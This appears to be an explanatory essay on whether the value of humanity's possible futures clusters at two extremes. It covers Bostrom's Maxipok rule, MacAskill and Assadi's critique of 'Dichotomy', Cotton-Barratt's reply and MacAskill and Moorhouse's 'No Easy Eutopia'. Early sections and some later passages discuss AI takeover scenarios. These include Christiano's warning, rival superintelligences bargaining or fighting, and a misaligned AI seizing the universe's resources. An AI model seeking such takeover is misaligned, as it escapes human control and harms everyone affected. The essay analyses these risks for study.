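Christiano's warning is the only one of these directly about takeover. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. But a takeover could still lead to different outcomes. In 2023 he estimated that most people would survive about half of all AI takeovers, and he has said nothing to suggest that the survivors' futures would all be worthless.

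### Rivals who keep up

Fast AI progress could still produce an extreme outcome by making a small lead decisive. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI eventually makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a company one month behind is missing more than four years of progress at the old pace. Yet in both endings, the Chinese AI gets a deal despite being weaker than the American one, because fighting it would cause heavy losses.

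Leads have also been small in practice. Several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the scenario to put two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain.

Rivalry among AIs can change the shape of a forecast without changing its average. Cappelen and colleagues accept a fifth survival story, suggested by the philosopher Leonard Dung, in which aligned AIs hold misaligned ones in check. In their simple model of it, each superintelligence has a 40% chance of being aligned. If only one exists, humanity has a 40% chance of getting all the resources and a 60% chance of getting none. If very many exist and they bargain, about 40% of them are aligned, and humanity gets about 40% of the resources. The first forecast has a peak at each extreme, while the second has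 a single peak in the middle.

The model assumes that alignment succeeds or fails separately for each AI. If all the companies use the same flawed method, their AIs may all be misaligned, and the two peaks at the extremes return. Cappelen and colleagues also warn that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, that misaligned AIs might be able to kill people easily even with aligned ones guarding against them, and that aligned AIs might be weaker because making them safe reduces their ability. None of these problems depends directly on how fast AI improves, though a rushed company has less time to fix them.

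The AI Futures Project prefers a future with a deliberately long middle period. In "AI 2040: Plan A", which Rodriguez and Cox describe, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of solving alignment and spreading power widely. Thomas Larsen, who helped write both scenarios, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If such a deal began in 2026 and had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 75% chance of lasting until 2040.

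## Does almost all the value of possible futures lie at the two extremes?

Possible futures could vary enormously and still have values that cluster at two extremes. Tom, the imaginary forecaster, gave most of his probability to a middling future, but his forecast of value would still have two peaks if that future's value were close to either end of the scale.

The answer affects what people who care about the distant future should work on. If nearly every future is either almost worthless or almost ideal, they can do little except make the worthless ones less likely. If many futures fall in between, they can also try to turn mediocre ones into good ones.

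### Safety before speed

The case for concentrating on catastrophe goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so each century of delay in settling space means that an immense number of possible people never live. Faster technological progress would reduce that loss, but Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the largest possible total of happiness.

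Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made the same point without assuming that anyone leaves Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ people could live full lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Nick Bostrom again recommended Maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but called it a rule of thumb "at best". The rule does not cover permanent losses too small to count as drastic.

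### A rescue that makes things worse

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that ignoring those smaller losses can lead people to make the future worse. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money at their disposal. The action's impact is the difference in expected value:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future in the two cases if no catastrophe happens. Catastrophe is assigned a value of zero. The first term, existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided.

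In their example, small terrorist groups have become able to build a biological weapon that could kill everyone. Governments could respond by forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without this government has a value of 1, the sums are:

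- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Overall impact: −0.04

Anyone following Maxipok would choose the world government, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. On these assumptions, it would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. An invented case can show that the rule sometimes fails, but not how often.

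Dichotomy would make Maxipok safe by guaranteeing that such cases never arise. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe "is very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Under this claim, nearly all the probability lies in one cluster near zero and another at some high value, and nothing people do can change that. A forecast can have two peaks without meeting this definition, for example if people could create a middling future but probably won't.

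MacAskill and Assadi trace the idea to a comment by Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He accepted that the concept would be less useful if scenarios varied continuously.

### Why the middle might be empty

In the same comment, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. If so, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

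An argument from economics supports this. People get less and less out of spending more on themselves, but doing good can stay equally worthwhile however much they spend on it. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(*x*) + 0.001*y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on doing good. One more unit spent on themselves adds about 1/*x*, while one more spent on doing good adds 0.001, so they would spend the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything beyond that on doing good. Someone with 500 units would therefore spend nothing on doing good, while someone with a million would spend 99.9% on it. If future people are rich enough, even those with only a faint wish to do good could spend most of their resources on it.

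MacAskill and Assadi reply that people will spend great wealth on whatever they can never get enough of, which may have nothing to do with what is good. Some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest, competition between them can use up any amount of wealth. Others may sincerely try to do good by filling space with temples to their god. A dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind.

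These replies refute the claim that nearly every surviving society would end up in the same place. They are weaker against the claim that many would, but that claim is not enough to establish Dichotomy, because the remaining societies could end up anywhere between the two extremes.

The middle could also be empty if value has a ceiling that most surviving societies would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, who have ended war and restored the natural world. Intuitively, no future is so much better that it would be worth accepting a 99.9% chance of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of getting it. One way to express this is

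*V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)

where each *v* is one individual's wellbeing and *f* is a function that always rises but flattens out towards a limit.

The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough for today's world to be far below it, or there would be little to gain from protecting the future. Even then, the ceiling would make no practical difference if it applied to the whole universe and the universe contained many alien civilisations. In that case, humanity could change the total only slightly, and a very short stretch of a curve is almost straight, so twice as many happy people would add almost exactly twice as much value.

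Suffering causes a more serious problem. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which vast numbers of beings suffer horribly throughout very long lives. A gamble might painlessly prevent this future, but would otherwise make it ten times larger. It seems fairly plausible that one should take the gamble only if the chance of the larger future is below 10%, which means treating ten times as much suffering as ten times as bad. If the value of happiness has a low upper limit and the badness of suffering has no limit, surviving futures could range from slightly bad to almost unimaginably bad, with no reason to cluster. The worst could use all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems to produce suffering. Even a minuscule chance of that could outweigh every happy future, so someone with this view might want humanity to die out, which is contrary to Maxipok's purpose.

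The third defence of Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources might be so much better than all the others that only futures devoted to them would score well. This defence doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium is whatever hardware generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. They consider the claim that other likely good uses are, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the best.

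Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but this doesn't support the claim that almost all the value of possible futures lies at the two extremes. Somebody will be choosing among the possibilities, as in Garfinkel's example of aircraft windows.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling adds the same small amount, and pleasure may work similarly.

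MacAskill and Assadi also suggest comparing ten years as good as your best experiences so far with three days of the best experience possible, followed by nearly ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so people who prefer the first option don't seem to think the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as their own best. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience. People did not evolve to be happy, and other kinds of mind might feel far greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

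### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium is thousands of times better than anything else, some people may not want to produce it. If one group controls 30% of the galaxies and fills them with valorium, while other groups build temples in the rest, the future has about 30% of the maximum value. The share could be any size, and people could change it, for instance by influencing who holds power when space settlement begins. A small change in the share wouldn't count as preventing an existential catastrophe, but it could be worth a great deal. This is the best argument against Dichotomy because it holds even if some societies converge on the good or valorium is extraordinarily valuable.

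One reader of the paper objected that dividing resources among a very large number of groups might produce two peaks after all, because independent choices would average out, as in Cappelen and colleagues' model of many bargaining AIs. If each of 10,000 equal groups had a 40% chance of choosing valorium, futures without extinction would cluster around 40%, and extinction would form the other peak at zero.

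This restores the shape that Dichotomy requires, but people could still move the upper peak. If better education or institutions raised each group's chance from 40% to 45%, the whole cluster would move up. The cluster would spread out again if the groups' choices were linked.

The other general argument in *Beyond Existential Risk* is that nobody should be confident about how value is distributed across possible futures. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one in which futures are worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and another in which their value is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Overall, they should then put a 40% probability on a future worth between 10 and 90, a range the first theory rules out.

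This reasoning could fail if far more were at stake when Dichotomy is true, because the theories that support it would then dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi answer that averaging in this way leads to absurd results. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as ordinary uses, a 1% chance that it is 100,000 times as good, and a 0.1% chance that it is 10 million times as good. These possibilities contribute 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the average, and the contributions keep growing as the theories become more extreme, so the right choice would always depend on the most extreme theory anyone could think of.

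They also consider a defence of Maxipok that doesn't need Dichotomy, which is that the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values may all fade eventually, so that only catastrophes have permanent effects. But they think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Even if they are wrong, the defence only supports preventing the end of any civilisation that humans started, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. That rule would give people little reason to work on AI alignment, because AIs that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation of their own.

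### A weaker form of Dichotomy

On the Effective Altruism Forum page *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objected that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked an unusually strong version of Maxipok. He argued that only an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy could support it, and that Bostrom probably never believed that version. He also argued that people should judge a rule of thumb by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, because it is neither true nor false.

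Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker claim more plausible: of the things that could lock in, have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes, most would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would have been without any such lock-in. Losses that large already count as existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would try to prevent them.

Some cases fit this claim well. A misaligned AI that uses the whole universe for its own projects could easily destroy more than 90% of the value, as could a permanent dictator with no interest in anyone else's welfare. But other lock-ins would destroy much less. A rule for dividing up space may destroy up to half the value if it halves the share that goes to the groups who would use it best, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that an even split of the universe is an exception to the claim. A constitution that makes every reform slightly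 too difficult might waste a tenth. Nobody has listed enough possible lock-ins to show which kind is more common.

Even if most lock-ins were catastrophic, the milder ones could matter as much in total. Preventing one loss of 95% is worth the same as preventing nineteen losses of 5%, each considered separately. Mild lock-ins would deserve as much attention if they were nineteen times as common or nineteen times as easy to prevent. The weaker claim is a good reason to look at catastrophes first, but not to ignore everything else.

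Maxipok also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on how value is distributed. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should last forever.

### Pleasant futures that fall short

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a civilisation could miss most of the available value without anyone in it noticing, even if it were rich and everybody got most of what they wanted. They use "eutopia" for a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They measure value with gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between that one and extinction.

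They give many examples of mistakes that could ruin an apparently wonderful future:

- People might own digital minds as they own software today. Those minds could vastly outnumber humans and live much worse lives than they might have had.
- People might instead give digital minds the vote and lose control to them, which would be a disaster if human values matter in their own right.
- A society might fill space with blissful minds that have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. If happiness is all that matters, that is ideal. If it isn't, the society has wasted nearly everything.

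Most of these choices have no safe option, because what one moral theory recommends is a catastrophe according to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse think past and present societies show how easily such mistakes happen. Slavery did not seem obviously wrong to many people who lived with it, and the suffering of farmed animals today may outweigh most or all of the improvement in human lives.

They suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, as in Yudkowsky's argument that one missing ingredient could ruin everything. In their simple model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product of *N* factors averages 1/2ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile also scores only about 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

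In this model, most futures are worth close to zero, with a long, thin tail of better ones. The distribution has one peak rather than two, so MacAskill can reject Dichotomy and still think that most futures in which humanity survives will be worth only a small fraction of the best.

The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. They may be correlated, because how well a society reasons and listens to its critics could affect most of them. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high as with independent factors, even though each factor's average would be the same.

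Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. Anyone who accepts it should rate a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction above many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. They add that someone could agree with this and still think it wrong to take that gamble with other people's lives.

### How the answer depends on what matters

Whether an outcome is intermediate in value depends on how the value of a future grows with its size, and on how suffering counts against happiness. The table shows the value of two futures under four theories that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, as a percentage of the best feasible value. One future is the common-sense utopia, confined to a single star. In the other, people put half of the reachable galaxies to the best possible use and leave the rest empty. In the last two rows, the upper limit on value is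 low enough that the common-sense utopia reaches at least half of it.

| Theory of value | Common-sense utopia | Half the galaxies at their best |
|---|---|---|
| Value adds up without limit | Almost 0% | About 50% |
| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | Almost 0% | About 50% |
| What humanity adds has a low ceiling, with good and bad counted separately | At least 50% | Near 100%, but below 50% with even one star's worth of suffering |
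| What humanity adds has a low ceiling, with bad subtracted from good first | At least 50% | Near 100% |

On the first two theories, a happy civilisation around one star is barely better than extinction, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But a divided universe has an intermediate value, so Dichotomy fails. The last theory comes closest to supporting Dichotomy, since most societies that survive and avoid great suffering would end up near the maximum possible value.

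MacAskill and Moorhouse find that last theory implausible. If a universe had a million galaxies full of suffering, and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance it exactly, its total value would be zero, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would then make this universe mostly great, which seems absurd. But the other theories also have consequences that many people would reject. The first implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

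Someone who can't decide between theories may give an outcome an intermediate value that none of the theories gives it. In one of the paper's examples, a person divides their belief equally among three theories that score the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the person would value a guaranteed common-sense utopia as much as a 53% chance of the best future.

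That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three theories. If the gap were 1,000 times as important on the first theory, the weighted average would fall to about 0.002. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible methods of comparison give more weight to theories without a ceiling, but they draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

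### Where the effort goes

Nobody appears to have measured how people divide money and work between preventing catastrophe and improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill offers what he calls a rough guesstimate that, across society as a whole, the second task is 10 to 100 times more neglected, after adjusting for the quality of the work. Taken literally, that would give it about 1% to 9% of the combined total. He also thinks people who care about the distant future give it less attention than preventing catastrophe, where work on AI safety and protection against engineered diseases has grown in recent years.

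He expects the imbalance to last, because people have selfish reasons to prevent disasters. The US government values reducing its citizens' risk of death at around $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. But hardly anyone would pay to make sure distant galaxies are put to good use.

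There is also more to gain from improving surviving futures than from preventing catastrophe, if MacAskill's figures are roughly right. With an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one, raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

He also gives a numerical example to support his point that a world in need of rescue is likely to be poorly managed. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible value if it survived. A badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the future they have saved has an expected value of 1.9% of the best feasible value.

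MacAskill still doesn't claim that improving surviving futures should come first, because it is unclear whether anyone can improve them. On his numbers, the total possible gain is 36 times as large, but that advantage would disappear if the same effort solved less than 1/36 as large a share of the problem. Preventing a war or a plague is hard, but the goal is clear, whereas someone trying to improve the values of a civilisation a million years from now may not know which changes would be better.

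MacAskill and Assadi therefore suggest starting with decisions that could soon become permanent. They want people to work on any "grand challenge", an event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and major treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Both would leave more time to find out which arrangements are best.

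Some projects could count as either preventing a catastrophe or improving a surviving future. MacAskill counts a future as a catastrophe if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. By that definition, stopping an AI-enabled coup would prevent a catastrophe if the dictator would have wasted almost everything, but would improve a surviving future if the dictator would have built something mediocre.
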